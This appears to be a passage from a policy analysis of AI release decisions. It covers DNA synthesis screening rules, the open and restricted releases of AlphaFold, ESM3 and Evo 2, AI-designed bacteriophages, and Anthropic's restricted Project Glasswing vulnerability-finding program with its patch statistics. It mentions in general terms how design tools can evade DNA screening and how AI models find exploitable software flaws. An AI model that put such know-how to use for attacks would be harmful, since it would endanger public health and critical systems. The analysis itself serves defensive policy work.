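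| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | In place since October 2024, with ministers considering legislation |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, if the act passes | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |

The American policy is the most developed. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening software and verify that it meets them. Approved suppliers must send orders through verified software, check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

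The security nonprofit NTI lists further strengths of the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NIST will run adversarial tests on the software and on suppliers, which should provide the independent evidence that the Paraphrase Project lacked. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use. Reports of flagged orders will go directly to agencies such as the FBI, so an attacker whose order fails screening may be investigated. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

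But the duty falls on federally funded buyers, and it reaches suppliers only if they want to sell to those buyers. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy elsewhere. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. That figure understates the gap for attackers, who are unlikely to be applying for federal grants. The policy protects against them mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. NTI thinks that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but nothing requires it, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

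王 reports other limits. The policy covers newly sold benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy back those older machines or accept them as trade-ins. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder, but finds some of its key wording vague. A future administration could also revise the policy. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one bill that covers every supplier.

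In Britain, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT), sets expectations for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA, and for makers of benchtop machines. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. These expectations are broader than the American ones, but there is no penalty for ignoring them. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering new legislation, and that one option was to add screening to existing laws.

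The European proposal of December 2025 would go furthest, but it offers no protection until it becomes law. Mehta and Hopkins explain that it would require member states to audit suppliers according to risk, with penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue.

Elsewhere, companies largely decide for themselves whether to screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt the international technical standard published in 2024. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and attest that they screen.

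American rules can still affect foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for around 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases of synthetic DNA. They argue that making screening a condition of selling there could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to comply too. The present policy will probably achieve less, because a supplier can ignore it and still sell to private American buyers.

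### Proteins unlike any known one

The patch also depends on the disguised protein having a known relative. A better comparison can detect more distant relatives, but not a harmful protein that resembles nothing in the database. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders may be able to cover nearly all the known dangers, but they have no list of the unknown ones to work through.

Wittmann and colleagues concede in their 2026 study that existing screening software would be ineffective if design tools could produce working proteins with minimal similarity to natural ones. They judge current models largely incapable of this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly predicts that advances in protein design will gradually undermine screening, but that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for many years.

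The obvious remedy is to predict what a sequence would do, even if it barely resembles anything known. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because the laws of physics and chemistry rule out most possible proteins, leaving patterns that a model can learn. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, then moving to more complicated functions. As of July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues knew of no such system ready for suppliers to use. A developer about to release a much more capable design tool therefore can't count on another quick patch.

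Design tools might also help suppliers by marking their output. Google DeepMind has built a prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a possible aid to screening. The watermark is meant to give suppliers evidence of where a design came from without changing the protein's function. It would be most useful if many developers adopted it before releasing their tools, since it can't identify designs made with tools people have already downloaded.

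## Protein and genome design: open models and data left out of training

The developer of a biological design tool decides who can use it before a DNA supplier sees an order. Three developers have published their reasons for releasing their tools: Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, the company EvolutionaryScale for ESM3, and the nonprofit Arc Institute for Evo 2.

| Model | Release | What it does | Who could get it |
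|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Predicts a protein's shape | Anyone could download the code or look up predicted shapes |
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Predicts how proteins, DNA and other molecules fit together | Anyone could use a website for non-commercial research |
| AlphaFold 3 | November 2024 | The same | Academics could request the weights |
| ESM3 | June 2024 | Proposes new proteins | Anyone could download a small version, while larger ones ran on the company's service |
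| Evo 2 | February 2025 | Analyzes and proposes DNA sequences | Anyone could download the weights, code and training data |

### Who gains from these models

Much of the benefit goes to medical research. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help work out the structure of a malaria protein. The team could then show where transmission-blocking antibodies attach to it, which helps in designing a vaccine. Other researchers use AlphaFold to study enzymes that break down plastic. Evo 2 can help interpret a patient's genes. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, it was over 90 percent accurate at distinguishing harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

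Somebody could use a design tool to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Griffin and colleagues take this threat seriously, but they also report that some specialists consider the task technically complex and that methods without AI seem much easier to them. Using the tools well takes scientific training. The tools produce only a sequence on a computer, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that the laboratory work still has to be done. BioNews reports that Evo 2's developers consider laboratory validation expensive and slow.

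In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these releases are far from sufficient for an attack. An amateur would gain little, because they couldn't do the laboratory work even with a design. A state program might be able to train its own model. The groups in the Goldilocks zone are probably those that are trained and have a working laboratory but can't design sequences themselves. Few such groups want to cause a disaster, so attempts should be rare, but a single success could be extremely damaging.

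### AlphaFold: from open code to a server and back

DeepMind began considering the risks of AlphaFold in 2020. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. DeepMind concluded from these discussions that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts also argued that free access would do the most good. An internal committee then endorsed publishing the code and a free database, which grew to over 200 million predicted structures. DeepMind added that future advances would need careful evaluation.

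For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind relied more on a comparison with existing tools. After consulting more than 50 experts, Griffin and colleagues concluded that the model was safe to release because it did not materially increase risk compared with "other readily available state-of-the-art structure prediction tools". This baseline is unusually explicit, but those tools presumably included AlphaFold 2, so DeepMind was partly comparing the new model with its own earlier release. Repeating such comparisons over several generations can lead to the "boiling frog" problem.

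On the same day, Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) claimed an improvement of at least 50 percent over existing methods in predicting how proteins interact with other types of molecules. An improvement that large can avoid adding material risk only if it does not help with the steps that hold attackers back. That is plausible for AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures and does not propose new proteins, but outsiders can't check because the published statement lists the steps of DeepMind's assessment without giving its findings on particular threats.

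At first, scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which limited them to ten predictions a day. DeepMind also tested blocking a small number of viral protein sequences on the site, hoping to learn how to screen requests to more powerful models later.

DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3 through a website to balance access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Its spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. *Nature* published the research without the code, and its editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, mentioned biosecurity among the factors the journal considers in such cases (Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024)). But the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology's *Why AlphaFold3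 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. DeepMind's own risk assessment also gave it no strong reason to hold back the code.

Scientists objected almost immediately. In the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that a *Nature* reviewer had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. They also argued that the daily limit kept anyone from testing claims about the model on a large scale. After more than 500 people signed, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so in November 2024. The license excluded commercial organizations, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

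Pressure over reproducibility changed the form of the release, and there is no sign of new evidence about risk. In its brief announcement, Google gave advancing research as the reason and did not include a new risk assessment. It should have included one, because the May assessment was for a website that DeepMind controlled, while the weights would run on universities' computers.

### ESM3 and Evo 2: filtering the data

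EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 in three sizes through its own service, which Nagel (2024) reports was initially a closed trial, and let the public download a small open version. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company altered the open version by removing data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. The company explained these changes only with a brief statement that safety is important.

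EvolutionaryScale already knew that its ESM3 models could propose proteins quite unlike natural ones. Its paper *ESM3* reported a new fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58 percent similar to that of the closest known one. The company kept the larger models on its own service, and for the downloadable version it relied on a smaller size and filtered training data as safeguards.

The model card limits the open version to non-commercial use, but EvolutionaryScale's website describes it as MIT-licensed, which would allow commercial use. The difference matters to a drug company, but it hardly affects whether the release favors defense or offense, because an attacker would ignore either license.

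Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights, code and training data so that researchers around the world could build on the model. Because of ethical and safety concerns, it left viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data.

Arc Institute tested whether the exclusion had worked. Its March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports that the model was worse at tasks involving human viruses, and that its output was "effectively random" when testers tried to get it to produce proteins from dangerous viruses. This is better evidence than a developer's statement that it removed the data, because it measures the effect of the removal. The results apply only to the model that Arc released, and Arc acknowledges that more capable models will need further safety work.

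In February 2025, Arc described Evo 2 as able to design genomes as long as those of simple bacteria, but nobody had yet shown that a complete genome designed by such a model would work in a living cell.

### The first working AI-designed viruses

That demonstration came from some of Evo 2's own developers. They posted a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published the work on August 6, 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that researchers from Stanford University and Arc Institute used both generations of Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Of the 285 designs, 16 worked. Viruses like these might eventually help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

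In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Patrick Cai of the University of Manchester calls the work an important milestone. Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University is less worried about security than some commentators, because few of the designs worked and each one had to be tested in a laboratory. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, argues that the results were much less novel than the headlines suggested, and compares the model to one that has learned a famous poem and recites a version of it. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that the viruses were more than 90 percent similar to existing ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can help design a small working genome, but not that it can design a pandemic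 virus.

In a commentary published alongside the research, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University treat it as settled that people will be able to design viral genomes with AI, and doubt only whether society can oversee the work well enough. They want the law to require screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, rather than leave the decision to suppliers.

The developers share much of this concern. Brian Hie, who led the research, told Zimmer (2026) that they left out the viruses because "we just wanted to be extra careful". China's *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reports that Hie's team advises anyone designing whole genomes to consult safety specialists throughout the project. The team also thinks existing safety frameworks can be adapted to this kind of research.

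Hanke credited the developers for the precaution, particularly since nobody had told them what to do. A US National Institutes of Health policy issued shortly before the article restricts experiments that would make biological agents more harmful, but it doesn't prohibit work done only on a computer unless an "entity of concern" is involved. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio told Scientific American that the field is "running on a lot of goodwill".

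### What an open model can become

Inglesby and Hanke, quoted by Kovac in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, conclude that leaving data out of training is a "commendable" safeguard. They say it lowers the risk at release but can be partly undone, and that it is still unknown how easily or how far.

Arc's tests therefore show only what Evo 2 could do at release. As with any open-weight release, an estimate of expected harm has to include harm from the modified versions that people are likely to make during the chosen period, even if the original is nearly harmless.

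A developer can't predict a model's uses from its own plans for it. Griffin and colleagues stress that AlphaFold is not a design tool, yet Wankowicz and colleagues praised the open release of AlphaFold 2 partly because other researchers had modified the code for protein design. A risk assessment that considered only structure prediction would have missed that use. By March 2026, people had downloaded Evo 2's models more than 100,000 times from one popular site, and Arc Institute describes outside teams using or adapting Evo 2 to study Alzheimer's disease, farm animals and the way DNA folds. These uses are legitimate and a large part of the case for openness.

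Whether the release of Evo 2 favored defense therefore depends on what it is compared with. Leaving out the dangerous viruses almost certainly favored defense compared with publishing the same model trained on everything. The main drawback was that the model became less useful to people studying those viruses for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. A stricter comparison is with offering the model only as a guarded service, which Arc could have done because it launched a web interface, Evo Designer, along with the weights. The verdict is unclear in that comparison. Releasing the weights gave many scientists a model they could build on, but Arc also gave up control over later versions, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk that adds.

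Allison Berke of the research organization RAND told Scientific American that it is unclear how a model's training data translate into what it can do, or whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses mean that the full ability is six months away or much further. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, recommend that evaluators consider plausible later gains as well as what a model has demonstrated on one occasion, which seems like the minimum for models with open weights.

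### Openness and managed access

Supporters of openness argue that science depends on other people being able to check a result and build on it. Wankowicz and colleagues add that universities increasingly can't afford to train such models, so if companies keep theirs closed, much of the research will end up in private hands. The opinion article *Developments in AI designed viruses*, from BMJ Group, argues for openness even for AI-designed viruses. Openness can also help security directly, as when the Paraphrase Project used design tools that anyone could download to find the gap in DNA screening.

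The opposing argument is that a developer can't undo an open release. The Evo team's restraint reassured Simon Clarke of the University of Reading, but he warned in the Science Media Centre collection that there is no guarantee everyone else will be as careful. Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University would be very cautious about extending the research to viruses that infect more complex life, and does not think anyone should do so yet without safeguards.

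These positions conflict less than they seem to. The open letter asked for the code of a model that predicts structures. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict access only to training data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous. A developer could satisfy both by publishing most biological models and restricting a few. The hard cases are general models like Evo 2, which are useful for nearly everything in biology, because somebody might later adapt them to do what the restrictions are meant to prevent.

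Managed access, which OpenAI and Anthropic already use for cyber models, is a middle course for such cases. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) discusses it for biology alongside built-in guardrails, such as software that flags risky requests or outputs for review. DeepMind already uses a mild form of managed access, though for reasons other than security, by giving AlphaFold 3's weights only to academics who request them.

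Restrictions also have drawbacks. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's white paper *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) argues that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk because these tools could matter a great deal for vaccines, agriculture and precision medicine. As with the cyber programs, vetting would probably be hardest on small applicants.

Benjamin Trump and colleagues propose making some restrictions temporary. If a developer's tests revealed a worrying capability, selected defenders would get early access to prepare. The developer would state in advance what must happen before wider release, such as an independent audit, an update to DNA screening software or a validated diagnostic test. A fixed number of days would work less well because assessing a biological risk can take months. By comparison, a White House order of June 2026 lets developers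 voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced cyber abilities.

Choosing the defenders would also be harder than in software, because the relevant experts work in hospitals, universities, public health laboratories and DNA companies worldwide, and many have no connection to an AI developer. Trump and colleagues want developers to choose defenders for their role and competence, and warn that a program limited to prestigious partners could become private gatekeeping. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program already gives vetted partners access to models for the life sciences, and Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes giving trusted researchers its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures.

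The best argument for managed access is that a developer can start with it and release the weights later. DeepMind moved AlphaFold 3 from a website to downloadable weights in six months, but it could not have recalled the weights once people had downloaded them. If the evidence about a model's risk is weak, it makes sense to start with managed access, unless an equal model is already public.

### Why a clean record says so little

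In September 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues said they were not aware of any misuse or harm related to AlphaFold. In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues said they knew of no credible report that anybody had used a biological design model to cause harm, or tried to. Both statements are useful because a string of attempts would have been alarming, but they are weak evidence that the releases were safe.

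As with GPT-2, the developer can't see how people use what they have downloaded. A bigger problem is that biological attacks are rare with or without AI. Griffin and colleagues describe the deliberate use of biological weapons as extremely rare since 1975, when an international ban came into force.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release doubles the chance of a catastrophic biological attack from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year. The chance of five years without an attack would fall only from 99.5 to 99.0 percent, so five such years would be very weak evidence that the release was safe. An assessor who began by thinking it equally likely that the release doubled the risk or left it unchanged would, after those five years, be only 50.1 percent confident that it had not raised the risk. It would take about 1,500 years without an attack to rule out the higher rate with 95 percent confidence.

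Griffin and colleagues put the excess deaths from COVID-19 at about 27 million. If an attack were that deadly, raising its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points would mean 27,000 more expected deaths a year. Nobody could detect this increase in risk from the record, but it could still outweigh a large benefit.

Defensive benefits are almost as hard to observe. If a design tool leads to a vaccine that deters an attack or stops an outbreak early, there may be no event to count. A catastrophe would not by itself show that the release was a mistake, because the attackers might have succeeded without the model.

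An assessor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, such as capability tests and trials on harmless stand-in tasks. The flagged DNA orders that suppliers must report under the new American policy may provide more evidence of this kind. Reports of attempted misuse would be more informative than a count of catastrophes, although most flagged orders will probably be innocent.

Berke thinks that US lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act, which would mean making rules only after the kind of event they are supposed to prevent. DeepMind's policy doesn't require such an event. Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without adequate safeguards, and that none had reached that level (The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to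 fight biological threats*). A threshold like this is only as reliable as the tests used to check it, and for open weights those tests would have to cover what the model could do after other people modified it.

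## Vulnerability discovery: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers get much faster feedback on a release in software than in biology, because programmers find and fix flaws every day and publish many of the results. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview has produced months of such results. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, and said that it did not plan to offer it to the public and that selected organizations were already using it to look for flaws in important software.

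### The decision of April 7, 2026

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to its strong coding and reasoning. This made the release harder to plan than that of Evo 2. Evo 2's developers could leave dangerous viruses out of the training data, but the coding ability that a hospital's programmers want is largely the same ability that helps an attacker break into the hospital's systems.

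In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

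Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, and feared that the capability would spread to people who would not use it safely. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It therefore gave defenders a head start through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's implicit baseline was a near future in which somebody releases an equally capable model without protections. In June, it estimated that many other companies would have models this capable within 6 to 12 months.

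Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, improving its coverage of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each organization had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners on that basis is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few recipients, although it favors the large organizations that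 R Street worried about. Anthropic also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Outside reactions differed. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the program "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

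### How capable was the model?

This dispute matters because a restricted release gives defenders little advantage if attackers can already use something as good. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has two "cyber ranges", which simulate multi-step attacks. Anthropic's first progress report, published on May 22 and also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), relays the institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both from start to finish. The institute cautioned that real systems often have additional protections, according to the technology blog Digital Applied (2026).

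Mozilla's experience with Firefox is closer to ordinary defensive work. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

Mythos Preview did not find everything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox. In August, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of cURL, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in its code. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that Aisle's own system then found six flaws that were assigned CVEs, the standard public identifiers for security flaws.

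Aisle's result suggests that different tools find different flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this is bad for defenders, because an attacker with another tool may find what the Glasswing partners missed. The result doesn't show that Aisle's system is better overall, since Aisle sells a competing service and searched cURL after its maintainers had dealt with Mythos's earlier findings.

### The first weeks

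By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

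Most of these figures come from partners examining their own software, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic withheld the details because publishing them before users had installed the patches would help attackers. This is a good reason, but it means the most favorable evidence for the program is the hardest to verify. Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that it had found 23,019 flaws, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Security specialists, mostly from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of the high or critical flaws. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be as serious as the model had estimated.

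By then, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it was probably undercounting patches, because maintainers do not always announce them. But it also called the low number a real problem. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

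Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model. This count isn't directly comparable with the 75, which covers only serious flaws in open-source projects. Still, Anthropic plausibly explains the faster repairs by noting that the companies were fixing code they owned, while most open-source fixes depended on volunteers. A developer might therefore prevent more attacks by giving a weaker model to people who can repair the software than by giving a stronger one to people who can only report problems.

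### Why checking and fixing became the bottleneck

Finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts a long time. Now a developer can run many copies of a model on many programs at once, so the number of suspected flaws depends mainly on how much computing somebody will pay for. People still have to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers then have to confirm the flaw before they can start fixing it.

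Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives 15 reports a week and can check 20. If better models raise the number of reports to 60 a week, the project will have 400 unchecked reports after ten weeks. A model that finds even more flaws would only lengthen the queue, unless it also helps check them.

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the same problem from a maintainer's side. AI reports are easy to generate, hard to process and rarely include a fix. Each takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them quickly. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw, so the team has to work out which reports describe new flaws.

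Anthropic's initial support was better suited to finding flaws than to fixing them. The $100 million in usage credits was 25 times the $4 million it gave to open-source security organizations. Many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, so credits can help with repairs too, but they do not pay volunteers to read vulnerability reports. In June, Anthropic announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. A $35 million fund followed in August, partly to patch widely used open-source projects. The fund also provides credits rather than cash, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

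### The counts in November

Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings on a public dashboard. By November 2, its models, including Mythos Preview, had produced 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (16.8 percent) and judged 6,009 to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws (12.4 percent).

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity used the dashboard's ledger, which lists findings individually. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were marked "withdrawn". Only 217 of the remaining 5,276 had a recorded fix.

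Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported these counts with some incorrect percentages. The article describes the 4,866 flaws that maintainers had received but not fixed as almost 13 percent of the 5,276, when they are 92 percent. The lower figure is their share of all 37,966 candidates. The correct shares are:

| Ledger entries on November 2 | Number | Share of all candidates | Share of the 5,276 |
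|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 7,349 | 19.4% | – |
| Neither duplicate nor withdrawn | 5,276 | 13.9% | 100% |
| Reported, with no recorded fix | 4,866 | 12.8% | 92.2% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Fixed | 217 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Poireault also describes all 5,276 as validated, which overstates Anthropic's results. Of the 5,087 reports on the dashboard, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, so some are probably false alarms.

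The number of fixes is also uncertain. The dashboard's total of 629 is almost three times the ledger's 217, and it is unclear why. Garrity's search found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, which also suggests the ledger misses many fixes. Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

VulnCheck concludes that fixes have stalled, because Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 candidates between September 8 and November 2, while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. The dashboard's total is more encouraging. In June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws, or 6.1 percent. If those figures are comparable with the dashboard's, the patched share has since doubled even though the number of reports has tripled. Maintainers would then be making considerable progress while the backlog continues to grow.

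Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) helps with two of VulnCheck's objections. Garrity takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings, so duplicates are evidence of poor sorting, not of lost time. Garrity also wonders how the true-positive rate could rise to 94.2 percent while duplicates accumulated. This is possible because Anthropic counts a duplicate as a true positive if the flaw is real. It also counts real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal use never reaches the affected code. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful the reports are.

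These totals cover Anthropic's work on open-source software and exclude what partners found in their own code, so they aren't enough to judge Glasswing as a whole. Many of the fixes that protect the most people may be in commercial products such as operating systems, for which outsiders rarely see a full list of fixes. The totals also don't measure how the releases affected attackers, which an econometric study has examined using exploitation trends.

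### What 45 reports meant for cURL

Anthropic had concluded that its own staff and contractors could not validate everything its models found, so in October it introduced OSS Scanner, a service that lets open-source maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

cURL joined at the end of October, and on November 5 it received 45 reports of security vulnerabilities in a single message. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts. Five of the 45 (11 percent) were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 (80 percent) were ordinary bugs with no real security consequences. Three were not bugs at all, and one was completely wrong, because the suggested change would have created the weakness it warned about.

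The maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 reports (91 percent) identified a real problem. That is close to the true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but only one report in nine was a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they described problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. By comparison, about 43 percent of the vulnerability reports that cURL had received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs.

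cURL isn't typical. It is one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, so a new search will probably find mostly trivial problems. Its maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A neglected project might get more serious findings from the same scan, though it would probably have fewer people to deal with them.

Stenberg (2026) argued in an October post, *ignore the slop*, that AI reports are typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because an AI found it would leave users exposed. The cURL team had volunteered for the scan because fixing bugs improves the program. But by mid-November it still had 11 of the reported bugs to fix, and Stenberg was considering leaving the service if the findings remained so trivial.

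### Coordinated disclosure with thousands of flaws

Anthropic follows the usual timetable for coordinated disclosure. It publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it. If a patch is ready sooner, Anthropic publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it.

The ledger lets outsiders hold Anthropic to this process without revealing the flaws too early. For each listed finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the code. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

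The number of flaws makes disclosure deadlines harder to meet. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that ten undisclosed findings had already passed the 90-day limit and that another 168 soon would. Garrity also thought that the extensions and exceptions in Anthropic's policy made it unclear when the company would publish.

A firm disclosure deadline puts useful pressure on a company that is ignoring a flaw, but if a volunteer has dozens of reports to handle, it could reveal flaws to attackers before anyone has had time to fix them. A flexible deadline avoids that danger, but users may not learn for many months that they are exposed. It would be reasonable to limit how many reports a project receives at once and send the most serious first. Anthropic already prioritizes high- and critical-severity flaws and considers how many reports a project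 is handling.

cURL's answer was to handle the minor reports in public. Stenberg posted all 45 as public issues over several days, so that other people could help assess and fix them. Attackers could read them too, but for trivial flaws the extra help is probably worth the small risk. This would be a terrible way to handle a critical flaw in a hospital's software.

### Outages after hurried repairs

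Patching faster can also cause damage. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) recounts a list by the former *New York Times* reporter Nicole Perlroth of failures in major American systems in November 2026: a Microsoft outage on November 12, a nationwide halt to flights on November 13, disruptions at major banks on November 16, and the failure of a classified National Security Agency network on November 17.

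Some people suspected an attack, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'*). Perlroth blamed the outages on pressure to install updates faster as AI uncovered more flaws. The Washington Sun then reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress much the same thing, an explanation also covered in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

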